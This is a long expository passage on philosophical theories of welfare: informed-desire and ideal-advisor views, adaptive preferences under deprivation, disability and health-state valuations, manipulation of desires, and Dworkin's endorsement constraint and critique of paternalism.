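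Each of these conditions addresses another way desires can go wrong. A weak-willed desire to avoid the dentist, for example, meets Sidgwick's condition but not Railton's. But the more conditions theorists add, the less the informed person resembles the person whose welfare they are trying to explain.

### Caviar and the ideal advisor

Griffin granted that he would want different things if he appreciated them all fully, but he might not be glad to get them as he is. Caviar is an acquired taste, and "you would do me no favour by giving me caviar now", he wrote, unless it was part of some training for his palate. The informed-desire theory implies that caviar would do him good, since he would want it if he knew what it was like to enjoy it. But Griffin lacks the educated palate he would need to benefit from it.

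The simple theory gives the right result, because Griffin doesn't want the caviar and won't want it when it's in his mouth. It can also explain why some tastes are worth acquiring. Heathwood, who loves Muzak and mashed potatoes, compares himself with a twin who loves Mozart and fine cooking. The twin may be better off because his desires are stronger and he is less likely to get bored with what he likes. But if neither will ever be able to afford a concert ticket, Heathwood is probably better off as he is.

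Most theorists who wanted to keep the information condition stopped asking what an informed Griffin would want for himself and asked instead what he would want his actual, uninformed self to get. This is the ideal-advisor theory, and Railton's version of it asks what the informed self would want the actual self to *want*. An informed Griffin would enjoy the caviar himself but presumably wouldn't give it to his actual self, who dislikes it, though he might recommend a little at a time. The change is useful whenever a person's needs depend on her ignorance. For example, someone who knows a city doesn't need a guidebook, but she can see that a newcomer would benefit from one.

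Nothing guarantees that the advisor wants what is good for the person. Heathwood imagines an advisor who finds his actual self's ignorance and bad taste pathetic, and who might think that anyone so uncultivated ought to be shot, or ought to get the caviar anyway. The obvious fix is to stipulate that the advisor is benevolent, and the philosopher Richard Arneson considered a version in which the advisor's only aim is to promote the advisee's welfare. But this version defines what is good for a person as whatever someone who wanted what is good for her would want her to get, so it doesn't help anyone who doesn't already know what is good for her.

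A better repair might be to ask what the advisor would want for his uninformed self if he were about to become that self again. This relies on ordinary concern about one's own future and doesn't mention welfare. It probably solves the problem of spite, since few people would want to punish themselves for bad taste. It is less clear that it solves the problem of contempt. An advisor with much richer experience might find the prospect of going back so bleak that he would rather die, and it would be absurd to conclude that death is best for a man who is quite happy as he is.

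Concern for other people raises a further difficulty. The father in the previous section, who died so that his sons could go to college, might well have wanted the same thing with full information, and so might his advisor. Mill's test leaves moral considerations aside, but a father's love for his sons need not be a moral consideration. Sobel acknowledges that it has proved hard to say which of a person's informed desires bear on her own welfare. Answering "those that aim at her own good" would make the account circular again.

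### Whether one person could know every life

The advisor must also know what the options are like, and Sidgwick's forecast requires her to know this from the inside. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that the whole approach was unworkable, and Velleman, Connie Rosati and Don Loeb published related criticisms between 1988 and 1995. Sobel later wrote that all four worried that nobody could have a perfect forecast of all the lives open to her. In his example, a woman who wants to compare all her possible first kisses can try one, but after many kisses she can no longer experience another as someone who has never kissed anyone.

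The same goes for whole lives. Part of the experience of spending one's life in a remote village is not knowing what it is like to live anywhere else. A woman who knew firsthand how it feels to be a concert pianist or a soldier could not also know how the village feels to someone who has never left it. Her temperament would also affect the comparison, since a restless person finds a quiet life dull and a placid person finds an adventurous one exhausting. An advisor with no temperament would have no basis for preferring either life.

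Suppose a person lives several possible lives one at a time, forgetting each before she starts the next, and gets all her memories back at the end. This lets her experience village life without knowing any other. But when the memories return, she has to look back on the village as someone who has also been a pianist. If she manages to see it again just as the villager did, she has put the other lives out of her mind and can't compare them.

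Another response is to require less of the informed person. Sobel notes that David Lewis required only perfectly accurate powers of imagination, and that Bernard Williams, who was writing about reasons for action, required only that a person have no false beliefs. Someone can imagine a life without having lived it, so she needn't lose her innocence to learn what innocence is like. It is unclear whether anyone could imagine very different lives accurately enough, without her own tastes affecting the result.

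For most purposes, a preference theorist doesn't need to require full information. Ron, who had pneumonia and asked for the wrong drug, could prefer the right one without knowing what it is like to be a soldier. Fumagalli's defence of informed preferences, which a later section examines, requires only accurate information and careful judgement. This seems the right standard for small choices. But if a woman is deciding whether to enter a convent, the two lives she is choosing between may be enough to cause the problem, because each would change what she cares about (also the subject of a later section).

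In 2009, Sobel still thought the informed-desire account of welfare was the most plausible one available, though he admitted that the criticisms he and others had made of it were serious.

### The authority of the informed self

Rosati and Loeb also questioned why the informed self should have any authority. Even if the informed self could know every possible life from the inside, the actual person's life would be just one of thousands it remembered, and it isn't obvious why its wishes should settle what is good for that person. Knowing more isn't enough, because information can change people's desires without correcting them. For example, a man who vividly pictures what happens in his stomach after every meal may lose his appetite without having learned that eating is bad for him.

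Sobel thinks that worries about being alienated from one's informed self are easy to exaggerate. Visitors to a town ask the locals which restaurants are good, and it would be weird to refuse their advice because it might lead to unfamiliar desires. A parent who says "try it, you might like it" is appealing to what the child would enjoy, even though the child doesn't want the food yet. Butter pecan ice cream already suits Sobel if he would like it if he tried it.

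These examples show that a person need not actually want a thing for it to suit her. But they all involve a little information and tastes that stay the same. A traveller trusts the local who likes the same kind of food as she does and has eaten in more of the restaurants. She would have less reason to trust someone whose years of eating had given him a different palate, and an ideal advisor with total information is much more like him. The objection is therefore strongest against the most demanding versions of the theory, which were the ones that promised to remove every mistake. (The same difficulty arises for coherent extrapolated volition, a proposal for AI systems that a later section describes.)

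### Why idealize at all?

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asked why a preference theorist should correct anyone's desires at all. His argument, which Sobel's paper was written to answer, compares desires to a watch. It makes sense to check a watch's battery because there is a correct time, and a watch in good order is more likely to show it. But if the time were simply whatever the watch showed, a weak battery couldn't make it wrong, and there would be no reason to check. Similarly, if wanting something is what makes it good for a person, her desires can't be wrong about her good, and it is hard to see why it matters what she would want with more information.

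Someone who holds the evidential view does not have this problem, because she has good reason to want a more reliable sign of what is good for a person. Enoch argues that only people who hold that view are entitled to this explanation.

Sobel reports that Enoch considers other reasons for idealizing. One is that informed desires give more plausible results than actual ones. Enoch grants this for the sake of argument, but replies that many different theories could give the right results and that a theory needs something else to recommend it. Another reason is that in ordinary life, people who are unsure whether something would be good for them try to learn what it would be like. Enoch thinks the best explanation is that they believe there is an independent fact to find out. His one large concession is that his argument does not refute someone who thinks ordinary ideas about value are confused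 and proposes informed desires as an improved replacement. Sobel points out that many prominent supporters of the theory have offered it in just this spirit.

Sobel's own answer is that a desire based on a false picture of something is not, in a sense, a desire for that thing as it is. In one of his examples, a woman wants to marry her high-school sweetheart, not knowing that they are incompatible. She wants a happy marriage to a man who suits her, and this marriage would not be like that. If wanting something is what makes it good for her, it matters whether she really wants this marriage. Information helps to answer that question, even if there is no prior fact about whether the marriage would be good for her.

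He compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The experimenters might clean her palate between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time and vary the order in which she tastes them. They can design the test without any view about which flavour ought to win. They want to convey to her what each ice cream tastes like, not which one is best for her.

This is a good reply to the suspicion that idealizing only makes sense if there is an independent right answer. But as an anonymous referee for Sobel's paper suggested, the taster presumably wanted all along to find a flavour she would enjoy, so the test may only tell her how to get something she already wants. Donald Hubin similarly takes disappointment as a sign that the person never intrinsically desired the thing she got. If he is right, theorists can explain many mistakes without giving any authority to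 desires that people don't have. Sobel responds that this doesn't help Enoch, who thinks that counting only some of a person's actual desires also needs to be justified.

Even if Sobel's reason for idealizing is sound, it supports less idealization than Railton proposed. It requires a person to know what an option would be like, but not to know everything else or never be weak-willed. And it applies to the cherry pie only if the option is eating the pie and then having an allergic reaction. If the option is just the taste of the pie, Heathwood's picture of it is accurate, and no further information would show that he didn't really want it. Enoch was not persuaded by Sobel's reason and replied in *Idealizing Still Not Off the Hook*.

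Eden Lin avoids the challenge by denying that preference theorists need to idealize. Summarizing his work for *Philosopher Spotlight*, Lin (2021) says that those who take welfare to depend entirely on people's favourable attitudes don't have to count the attitudes that people would have if they were fully informed or rational. (He is inclined to accept an objective-list theory, so he is not defending his own view.) The examples above give this position some support. The simple theory can already explain why the pie is bad for Heathwood overall and why pineapple would be good for Sobel. It can also explain the marriage, because the woman will stop wanting it or it will frustrate much else that she wants. But the theory implies that the man with the sheep's bone benefits from satisfying his desire to look after it. Whether that is a defect depends on how bad an undiscovered mistake is for the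 person who makes it.

### The man who counts blades of grass

Some people's desires seem misguided even though they know what they are doing. Rawls imagined an intelligent man who can solve difficult mathematical problems for a fee, but whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Bruckner points out that people who use such examples usually suppose that the man values something worthless, not that he has missed any facts or reasoned badly. Full information about what else he could do with his time might therefore not change his desire. Heathwood reports a suspicion that theorists who expect it to do so are unconsciously assuming that an informed person wants only what it is good to get. This would require some things to be good for people independently of their desires, which preference theorists deny.

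Critics often use Rawls's grass counter, a man who enjoys only counting grass, as a counterexample to preference theories. Rawls presented him as an exception to his proposal that people enjoy exercising their abilities, and enjoy it more when the activity is more complex. That proposal would explain why people who play chess and checkers equally well generally prefer chess. Rawls said that we would first look for other explanations of the man's enjoyment, such as neurosis. But if it really is his nature to enjoy counting grass and nothing else, Rawls himself accepted that a life arranged around it is good for him.

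Many philosophers find this hard to believe. Richard Kraut's own example is a man who tries to knock down as many icicles as he can before they melt, and Kraut complains that the desire theory is "too accepting of desires as they stand." Lukas replies to such cases that one odd desire among thousands contributes very little. Bruckner notes that this reply doesn't work here, because the man has built his whole life around this desire.

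Bruckner proposes that satisfying a desire benefits someone only if she could, if asked, explain what she sees in its object in a way that makes sense to people who don't share the desire, even if they never come to share it. The grass counter passes this test if he says that counting is soothing, like a walk on the beach, or that he loves noticing how the blades differ. A cult member who can say only that the leader told him to drink the poison fails. Bruckner also thinks that if a woman watches the sunset every evening but can't say anything in its favour except that she was brought up to do it, satisfying this desire does her no good. The informed-desire theory would still have to count her desire if no fact or argument would change it.

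Bruckner's condition gives sensible results, but Lin (2016), in *Attraction, Description and the Desire-Satisfaction Theory of Welfare*, thinks it explains them wrongly. In his view, a preference theorist should say that the grass counter benefits because something about counting grass attracts him, whether or not he can describe it. This is close to Heathwood's view that only attractions matter to welfare, and it also explains the case of the man who turned on radios without getting anything out of it. Lin's explanation seems better, because a man who loves a piece of music but describes it badly does not seem to benefit less from hearing it than a critic does.

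Bruckner and Wolf, in *Belief, Desire, and Giving and Asking for Reasons*, reply that the nature of desire makes the two accounts agree in every case, and that Lin has only restated Bruckner's account. If having a desire involves being able to explain its appeal, they may be right about adults. But a baby who wants her mother can't explain anything, and it would be strange to conclude that she doesn't want her mother or doesn't benefit from getting what she wants.

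Neither account makes the grass counter's life admirable, and Heathwood doesn't think it is. He distinguishes a person's welfare from the excellence of what they do. To show that one can vary without the other, he imagines himself enjoying the piped music in a dentist's waiting room while his twin listens to a Mozart piano concerto through headphones. They want what they are hearing equally strongly and enjoy it equally. The twin has better taste, but it is hard to see why he should be better off during that hour. Heathwood likewise thinks that the grass counter's life has little excellence but that this doesn't make it low in welfare, and that we would probably harm him by making him stop.

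This is easier to accept about an hour in a waiting room than about a whole life. Anyone who still thinks the grass counter is badly off has to name something he lacks besides information, such as friendship or achievement, and claim that it would be good for him even if he never came to want it.

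## Preferences shaped by deprivation or manipulation

Unlike Rawls's grass counter, who could presumably have done something else with his life, some people want little because little is within their reach. In *Sour Grapes*, Elster (1983) compares them to the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and declares that they are sour. If welfare consists in getting what one wants, the fox loses nothing by going without the grapes. But he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced that he couldn't have them. Elster argues in the book's title chapter that this makes it hard to cite the fox's preferences as a reason for giving the grapes to someone else.

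In a preface to a later edition of Elster's book, the philosopher Richard Holton remarks that the fable is a slightly inaccurate illustration. The fox has a false belief about the grapes, which he could correct by tasting one. An adaptive preference, in Elster's sense, is a desire that has itself changed to fit what is available. A fox with an adaptive preference stops wanting grapes without believing anything false about them, so giving him more information may not bring the desire back.

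Holton reports two objections that Elster makes to the utilitarian idea that we should satisfy people's desires. The first is that if desires could adapt to anything, every policy would satisfy them, so the idea would give no guidance for choosing between policies. The second is that the fox in the fable, who stops wanting the grapes he can't reach, would have been better off with the grapes, however well he adapts to going without them.

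### Adaptation, planning and learning

Some people deliberately fit their desires to their circumstances. A Stoic or a Buddhist may decide to want less and work at it. Elster calls this character planning and does not object to it. The fox's desire, by contrast, changes through a drive that works "behind his back". Elster adds that people who adapt in this way tend to belittle what they can't have, often more than they need to, whereas planners tend to learn to value what they can have.

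Learning also differs from adaptation. Suppose a woman moves from a village to a city and comes to prefer city life. If she would still prefer it after moving back, she has probably learned from trying both, but if her preference would reverse as soon as she was back in the village, it looks more like an adaptation.

It is harder to say what is wrong with the fox's way of changing. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, points out that the problem can't just be that the process is unconscious, since hunger and sleepiness arise unconsciously too. He proposes that adaptive preferences involve covert influence, meaning that the person is necessarily unaware of what explains her preference and so hasn't decided on it for herself. Bruckner (2011), in *Colburn on Covert Influences*, replies that this argument doesn't show that anything is wrong with preferences formed this way.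 The reply has some force where welfare is concerned. A man might fall in love with a woman because she reminds him of a teacher he adored, and be unable to feel the same way if he realized it. His love may be less his own doing than he thinks, but marrying her could still be very good for him.

### Contentment in deprivation

Amartya Sen applied the idea to people in severe poverty. In a passage that *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* (2026) quotes, he lists a destitute person who wants only to survive, a landless labourer intent on his next meal, a servant who works round the clock and hopes for a few hours' rest, and a subjugated housewife. Sen writes that all of them may have learned to "keep their desires in line with their respective predicaments." He also cites a health survey conducted near Calcutta in 1944, just after the Bengal famine. In it, 48.5%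 of widowers said they were ill or in indifferent health, compared with only 2.5% of widows, although widows were generally worse nourished. The survey recorded people's judgments of their health rather than their preferences, but it suggests how far deprivation can lower the standard by which people judge their own lives.

Nussbaum's *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options* describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who put up with her husband's abuse for years. Vasanti thought the abuse was painful and bad, but part of a woman's lot. She did not think it violated her rights, because she had no idea she had such rights. Nussbaum also describes Jayamma, who carried bricks at a kiln for less than the men earned and with no chance of promotion. She did not protest, because she took this to be how things were.

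These women differ from the fox in one respect. As *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, Elster's term covers only one type of adaptation, in which someone gives up a desire because it is painful to have it and be unable to fulfil it. Jayamma may never have hoped for a man's wage. But the objection to preference theories covers both kinds of case:

1. According to the theory, a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants.
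2. Some severely deprived people want little more than they have.
3. So the theory implies that their lives are going well, and that better conditions would do them little good.
4. In fact their lives are going badly, and better conditions would do them a great deal of good.
5. So the theory is false.

Serene Khader, who works on the ethics of development, argues that if development aims at satisfying preferences, agencies have an obligation to satisfy those that bad circumstances have deformed. Khader finds this implication deeply objectionable (quoted in Baber 2017, *Is Utilitarianism Bad for Women?*).

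An informed-desire theorist can dispute step 3. Richard Arneson, who once defended a preference theory, suggested that oppressed people fail to want freedom or education because oppression has damaged their ability to think about their situation, and that they would want these things if they could deliberate calmly with full information. But as *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* recounts, Arneson saw that the damage might be irreversible. A person harmed in this way might still endorse her small ambitions however carefully she thought about them. Arneson conceded that a preference theory would imply that her life was good, which was one of his reasons for moving to an objective-list theory.

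### Is the fault in the origin or in the content?

Elster objects to adaptive preferences because of how they arise. Nussbaum objects to the content of Vasanti's preference, arguing that a preference for putting up with abuse should not have the same role in social policy as a preference for protecting one's bodily integrity. Khader considers both origin and content but gives more weight to content. She defines an adaptive preference as one that is inconsistent with a person's basic flourishing, arose in conditions that were bad for flourishing, and would probably change if the person examined it in better conditions.

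The two diagnoses differ on one of Colburn's examples, a woman who is always very hungry and deliberately cultivates a taste for cheap food so that she can eat as much as possible. She knows why she made the change, so it is not the kind of process that worried Elster. But if the cheap food leaves her malnourished, her preference for it is inconsistent with flourishing, and Khader would have reason to call it adaptive. Conversely, a student might fail to get into a conservatoire, lose interest in music without noticing why, and become a contented vet. His preferences changed in the same way as the fox's, but hardly anyone would call his life stunted.

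Judging preferences by their content gives better results in both cases, because it is the woman's hunger that troubles us. But this judgement relies on a standard of flourishing that does not depend on what she wants, and preference theorists deny that such a standard exists. Critics can reply that we can see a malnourished woman is badly off without a full theory of flourishing. That reply is fair for malnutrition, but it is harder to agree about, say, a life spent in a convent.

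Perhaps the fault lies in how people reason. *The Irrationality of Adaptive Preferences*, a response to the philosopher Dale Dorsey's scepticism about the whole topic, proposes that some adaptive preferences involve a specific mistake, in which people change the meaning of the reasons for their new preference. For example, someone who wanted an interesting job and got a dull one might start calling whatever the dull job offers "interesting". This would explain why only some adaptations seem irrational, but not what is wrong in Jayamma's case if she never wanted anything else.

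### Wanting more without hoping for it

Baber denies that step 2 is true of most of the people in these examples, if "want" means "prefer". The difference between a desire and a preference has mattered little so far, but it matters here. A poor woman may have no desire for better conditions, in the sense that she never longs for them or thinks about them. She may still prefer them, in the sense that she would choose them if she could. She has picked the best of the options open to her, but she can still rank many other lives above it. On Baber's view, a preference theory easily explains why she is badly off: she is not getting what she prefers. The theory also gives a reason to change the institutions that stand in her way.

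This fits Nussbaum's own cases quite well. Jayamma would presumably have taken a man's wage for the same work if her employer at the kiln had offered it. Vasanti would surely have preferred a husband who didn't hit her, but she did not think of herself as entitled to one.

Baber's reply has two limits. First, it doesn't help with someone who has adapted completely and would turn down the better life if she were offered it. Such people may be rare, which matters a good deal for policy, but even one possible case is a problem for a theory of what welfare *is*. Second, nearly everyone prefers something they can't have. A rich man may rank many lives above his own because his neighbours have larger yachts. To explain why Jayamma is worse off than he is, a preference theorist has to compare how much each is missing, not just point out that neither has what they most prefer.

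Bruckner instead defends the adapted preferences themselves. He thinks many preferences that philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing, and that the person's own appraisal distinguishes these from the rest. The contented vet can think about his preference for treating animals, even learn how he came by it, and still endorse it. Bruckner's test seems right for him, but it is less reassuring about the woman whom injustice has crushed, since the same injustice may have shaped her appraisal (a problem for the next section).

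### Disability and illness

Disabled people often report that their lives are good, and outsiders often don't believe them. The philosopher Elizabeth Barnes objects to explaining these reports as adaptation. If a deaf person says she would not want to hear, calling her preference adaptive assumes that deafness makes her life worse, which she denies. How her preference arose doesn't settle whether she is right, because hearing people have also come to like the only lives they have known.

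*Disability, rationality, and justice* suggests separating preferences that are unreliable guides to a person's well-being from those that are unreliable guides to what justice requires. Only the first kind are irrational. Suppose a wheelchair user says she doesn't mind the steps at the town hall because she has plenty of other things to do. She may be right about how her life is going, but her contentment is still a poor reason for the town not to build a ramp. The same distinction helps with Vasanti, whose tolerance of abuse has no bearing on whether the police should protect her.

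Researchers can measure the disagreement between insiders and outsiders in the case of illness. In *The Utility of Different Health States as Perceived by the General Public*, Sackett and Torrance (1978) asked members of the public and dialysis patients to value life on dialysis. They used the time trade-off method, in which people say how much of a given span of life they would give up to spend the rest in good health. Someone who considers ten years on dialysis as good as four healthy years values dialysis at 0.4, where 0 is death and 1 is full health. The average value was 0.39 among the public and 0.56 among the patients.

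A health service's priorities may depend on whether it uses the public's or the patients' figure for the value of life on dialysis. The public values a year on dialysis at 0.39 of a healthy year, so restoring someone to health for that year would add 0.61. Patients value it at 0.56, so restoring them to health would add 0.44. A service that used the patients' figure would therefore have more reason to keep people alive on dialysis but less reason to look for a cure.

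The patients know more about dialysis than healthy people, who, when asked to imagine it, probably think about the treatment and forget how much of life goes on around it. But the patients may also have lowered their standards, or the unhappiest may have died or been too ill to take part. Comparing the averages can't separate these explanations. A later study by Dylan Smith and colleagues, *Misremembering Colostomies?* (2006), found that people who had once had a colostomy valued life with one less highly than people who still had one. So first-hand experience alone does not explain patients' higher figures, unless the former patients had forgotten what living with a colostomy was like.

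### Why a correct ranking can say so little

On average, both the public and the patients in Sackett and Torrance's study ranked dialysis above death and below good health, but they disagreed about how close it was to each. Even the patients' figure implies that they would give up more than four in every ten years of life to be healthy, so they still preferred health, however well they had adapted.

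People who choose under bad conditions can get their first choice and still be badly off. Suppose Sen's servant prefers her job to begging in the street. Her preference is probably correct, since begging would be worse for her, and anyone who took the job away for her own good would harm her. But she would have the same preference whether the job was nearly intolerable or fairly pleasant, as long as begging was worse. We therefore learn from her preference how the job compares with begging, but almost nothing about how well off she is. To find that out, we would have to know what else she would choose if she could, and how much she would give up to get it.

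Adaptation to deprivation makes it harder to infer a person's interests from her preferences, because it can remove the preferences that would show what she is missing. It has less effect on how she ranks the options she actually has, which she knows well. An aid agency deciding between a well and a clinic would learn much more by asking villagers which they would rather have than by asking whether they are satisfied with their lives.

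### Desires that somebody else put there

Deprivation usually shapes people's desires without anyone intending it, whereas advertisers shape them deliberately. Suppose the woman who ordered the haircutting machine is delighted with it and uses it for years. Heathwood says that she is better off for having it, and that this is the right result. In his view, a desire is not defective merely because an objectionable process produced it. If she broke her budget to buy the machine, the purchase may still be bad for her overall, because it will frustrate other desires.

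Some people would say that she doesn't "really" want the machine, or that the desire conflicts with her true self. Heathwood thinks this can only mean that the desire conflicts with many of her other desires. If it does, satisfying it may well leave her worse off on balance, and the simple theory can account for that.

This works for a gadget, because an infomercial leaves the rest of a person's desires in place. It works less well for thorough conditioning. If a cult raises a girl to want nothing except to serve its leader, few of her desires will conflict with serving him, and the more complete the conditioning is, the fewer conflicts Heathwood's test can detect. Heathwood can still say that the cult harmed her, because with a different upbringing she might have had richer desires and satisfied more of them. Instilling a desire in someone can be bad for her even if satisfying it is then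 good for her. Similarly, forcing grapes on the fox after he has lost his taste for them would do him no good, but he would have been better off if he had kept his appetite and been able to reach them.

However, if a company could make people love a cheap product intensely and lastingly, the simple theory would imply that it had benefited them, provided that the new desire displaced nothing they wanted as much. (A later section considers the incentive this could give an AI system to change people's preferences.) Heathwood accepts a similar conclusion about Parfit's drug, as long as the drug really appeals to the addict. The evidential view gives more grounds for objecting to the company, because a taste that grows out of a person's own experience is some evidence that the thing suits her, whereas the company chose this taste because it was profitable to satisfy.

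## The requirement that a person endorse what is good for her

If people can adapt to deprivation, or be taught by a cult what to love, they can be wrong about their own good. It does not follow that others can improve their lives by giving them things they do not value. Suppose a man with no interest in opera sits through forty performances because his wife's family is convinced that opera enriches people, and he never comes to value it. Even if opera is among the finest things there are, it is hard to see how the performances have made his life better.

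The endorsement requirement generalizes this reaction into the claim that nothing makes a person's life better unless she values or accepts it. It is a condition that can be added to different theories of welfare, rather than a complete theory itself. An objective-list theorist can hold that knowledge is good only for people who value it. A preference theorist can use the requirement to decide which desires count.

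### Versions of the requirement

Endorsement might be necessary for something to benefit a person, so that opera does no good to someone who doesn't value it, or it might be sufficient, so that whatever a person values is good for her. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who gave the requirement its best-known form, thought endorsement was necessary but not sufficient. Clayton (2002) illustrates Dworkin's view in *Liberal Equality and Ethics* by saying that playing the piano well might improve the life of someone who accepts its value, while being a couch potato might not improve a person's life even if she endorses it.

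The endorsement might also be actual or hypothetical. James Griffin requires both. *From Subjectivism and Pure Objectivism to Conditional Objectivism* explains that, on his view, a person benefits from getting what an informed version of her would want only if she actually wants it by the time she gets it. Griffin thought, for example, that giving him caviar before he had the taste for it would do him no favour. The paper itself proposes a less demanding condition, on which something on the objective list benefits a person as long as she would not rationally reject it after reflection.

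It also matters what she endorses and when. A monk might endorse his life as a whole but see no value in the singing it involves. If endorsing the whole is enough, the singing can still be good for him. A person might also value something before she gets it, while she has it, or only when she looks back in old age.

### Railton's internalism

Peter Railton's internalism, described in the first section, rests on a similar thought. It holds that something can be good for a person only if it could appeal to her, at least if she were rational and aware. Plant's *Life satisfaction and its discontents* quotes Railton as calling it "intolerably alienated" to think that a person's good could leave him unmoved. Plant's example is a poor, miserable artist whose work keeps being rejected, but who firmly judges that his life goes better than it would if he became an accountant. It is puzzling to insist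 that accountancy would be better for him.

Internalism is much weaker than the endorsement requirement, though. It requires only that what is good for a person be *able* to appeal to her, and perhaps opera could appeal to the man in the audience if he learned how to listen to it. Internalism doesn't imply that he must actually value opera before it does him any good, so that claim needs a separate argument.

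Some philosophers reject even internalism. In 2011, Alexander Sarch examined five arguments Connie Rosati had given for it and concluded that none succeeds. He also argued that the version of internalism Rosati considered best is inconsistent with every substantive theory of welfare.

The two sides can disagree about a man whose brain injury has left him unable to care about anyone. Internalists who don't consider what he would care about without the injury must say that friendship can no longer be good for him. An objective-list theorist can say that the injury is a great misfortune because it cuts him off from something good. But the internalist can reply that it is a misfortune because it stopped friendship from being good for him, and the example does not settle who is right.

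### Dworkin on volitional and critical interests

Dworkin set out his view in "Foundations of Liberal Equality" (1990), lectures whose material he later reprinted in *Sovereign Virtue*. His volitional interests include sailing well and staying away from the dentist. In one sense his life goes better when he does these things, simply because he wants to. His critical interests include being close to his children, having some success in his work and understanding a little of the science of his time. He thinks his life would be less successful without these things, and that he would be making a mistake if he didn't want them.

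Preference theories describe volitional interests fairly well. Critical interests are different, because a person can be wrong about them. Dworkin nonetheless argued that someone wiser could not improve a person's life by overruling her.

His reason comes from his view of a good life. Metapsychology's *Dworkin and His Critics* summarises the "impact model" as the view that a life succeeds to the degree that it makes the world a better place. Dworkin preferred the "challenge model", on which living well means responding in the right way to one's circumstances. On this model a life is more like a performance than a product, and Dworkin thought the quality of a performance depends partly on the performer's motives.

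Dworkin contrasted two views of how endorsement matters. On the additive view, friendships and achievements are good for a person in themselves, and her endorsement only adds to their value. On the constitutive view, which Dworkin held, they are not good for her in themselves unless she endorses them. On this view, other people's love doesn't make a misanthrope's life any better if he regards it as worthless.

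### The argument that paternalism defeats itself

Dworkin did not object to all paternalism. A law that makes people wear seat belts is meant to serve their volitional interests by helping them get what they already want, which is to stay alive and uninjured. He argued against critical paternalism, which tries to give people better lives than the ones they think good, for example by forcing an unbeliever to worship.

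1. Nothing makes a person's life critically better in itself unless she endorses it.
2. Critical paternalism makes her live in a way that she does not endorse, so as to make her life critically better.
3. Coercion cannot supply the missing endorsement, because an endorsement that someone else has manufactured is not genuine.
4. So the life that other people impose on her is not critically better for her.
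5. So critical paternalism defeats its own purpose.

Will Kymlicka, another liberal political philosopher, gave a similar argument. He held that other people cannot make someone's life better by running it on values that she does not accept herself. He accepted that people's beliefs about value can be wrong, but thought that a person's life improves when she leads it by her own beliefs. He too called policies that try to bypass these beliefs self-defeating.

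The argument is attractive because it opposes paternalism without claiming that people know what is best for them. A defender can admit that the unbeliever is making a terrible mistake and still deny that forcing him into church would help him.

### Achievements that people disown

Richard Arneson attacked the first premise with the case of Samantha, who has written an excellent poem. She denies that it has any value or makes her life better, because she has unthinkingly accepted a silly theory of art. Arneson grants that she would be better off still if she valued the poem, since a well-founded sense of achievement is a considerable good. But he thinks people can refuse to endorse something for weak or confused reasons, or for none, and that such a refusal should not cancel the good that thing does them.

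*Perfectionism and Endorsement Constraint* (Sládeček, 2021) mentions real artists and writers in a similar position, including Kafka, Wittgenstein and Francis Bacon, who were dissatisfied with work that is extraordinary by any other standard. Their dissatisfaction doesn't make the work worthless, but a defender of Dworkin can say that it is valuable to the rest of us and did nothing for the person who made it. Arneson considered this reply in Samantha's case, where it is more plausible than he allows, because the intuition that she has done something excellent is not quite the intuition that she is better off. Still, if a writer died believing that his masterpiece was rubbish, most people would think his life had gone better than he knew.

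One way to accommodate both thoughts is to ask whether something serves a person by her own standards, rather than whether she thinks it does. In a paper on Dworkin's views about the value of life, den Hartogh (1997) objects that Dworkin conflates what a person desires or finds pleasant with what contributes to her well-being as her own point of view defines it, even if she never perceives the contribution. Samantha's poem is good for her in the second way if she has always cared about writing well, but probably not if she has never cared about anything of the kind.

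Thomas Hurka, a philosopher who thinks governments may promote good lives, distinguishes a strong and a weak version of the premise. On the strong version, an activity has no value without endorsement, while on the weak version it has less value than it could have. Sládeček reports that Hurka reads Kymlicka as holding the weak version.

Only the strong version makes paternalism self-defeating. Suppose that studying Shakespeare is worth 10 to someone who values it, and that watching reality shows is worth 3 to someone who values them. If lack of endorsement takes away half the value, making a contented viewer study Shakespeare instead raises his total from 3 to 5. If it takes away all the value, as the strong version holds, his total falls to 0. Hurka thinks the strong version is absurd in particular cases. The example of the man at the opera gives the strong version some support, but that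 version has to be true of everything that could be good for anyone.

### Mistakes and integrity

In *Against Dworkin's Endorsement Constraint*, Wilkinson (2003) argues that the requirement faces a dilemma over people who make important mistakes. Either it applies to them, which he finds incredible, or it has exceptions and so rules out less paternalism than Dworkin wanted. Suppose a father thinks that the years he spent raising his daughter were worthless, because he wrongly believes that she despises him. It is hard to accept that his closeness to her did him no good. A defender could make an exception for people who reject something because they have the facts wrong. But many people reject what a government wants for them partly because of beliefs that the government considers false, such as religious beliefs. A government of convinced atheists could then say that a believer's objections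 to a secular life don't count.

Dworkin supports the first premise mainly by appealing to the value of integrity. On his account, which Clayton quotes, a person has ethical integrity when he lives as he does because he is convinced that this life is fitting for him and that no other would plainly be better. Someone who thinks he ought to live differently lacks integrity, and Dworkin held that no activity can benefit such a person, however well he does it.

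Wilkinson replies that other people cannot directly take away someone's integrity, as integrity is ordinarily understood. A politician who votes against her conscience to get a promotion compromises her integrity. If thugs drag her out of the chamber before the vote, they wrong her, but her integrity is intact. A man who attends church only because the police make him also seems to keep his integrity. His life may be worse, but not because he has betrayed his convictions.

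Integrity can even count in favour of interference. Dworkin discussed a Jehovah's Witness who asks for a blood transfusion although his convictions forbid it, and thought the man's right to autonomy entitles him to it. Wilkinson points out that the Witness is choosing against his critical interests as he understands them. If integrity were what mattered most for his life, it would be a reason to refuse him the blood. Respect for his choice is a more natural reason to give it to him, but that reason concerns how we may treat people, not what makes their lives good.

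### Influence without force

The second premise is true of forced worship, but a government can influence how people live without forcing them to do anything. Clayton imagines humanists who think religious lives are less successful than others and want the state to subsidise valuable secular activities. Believers can carry on as before, although their way of life becomes relatively more expensive. Some people may take up the subsidised activities and come to value them, so the policy works by changing what people endorse.

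Dworkin also thought people must find out for themselves what is valuable, and a subsidy might seem to interfere with that. Clayton answers that a private donor's subsidy would interfere in the same way, yet liberals, including Dworkin, think people may spend their own money encouraging others to live as they do.

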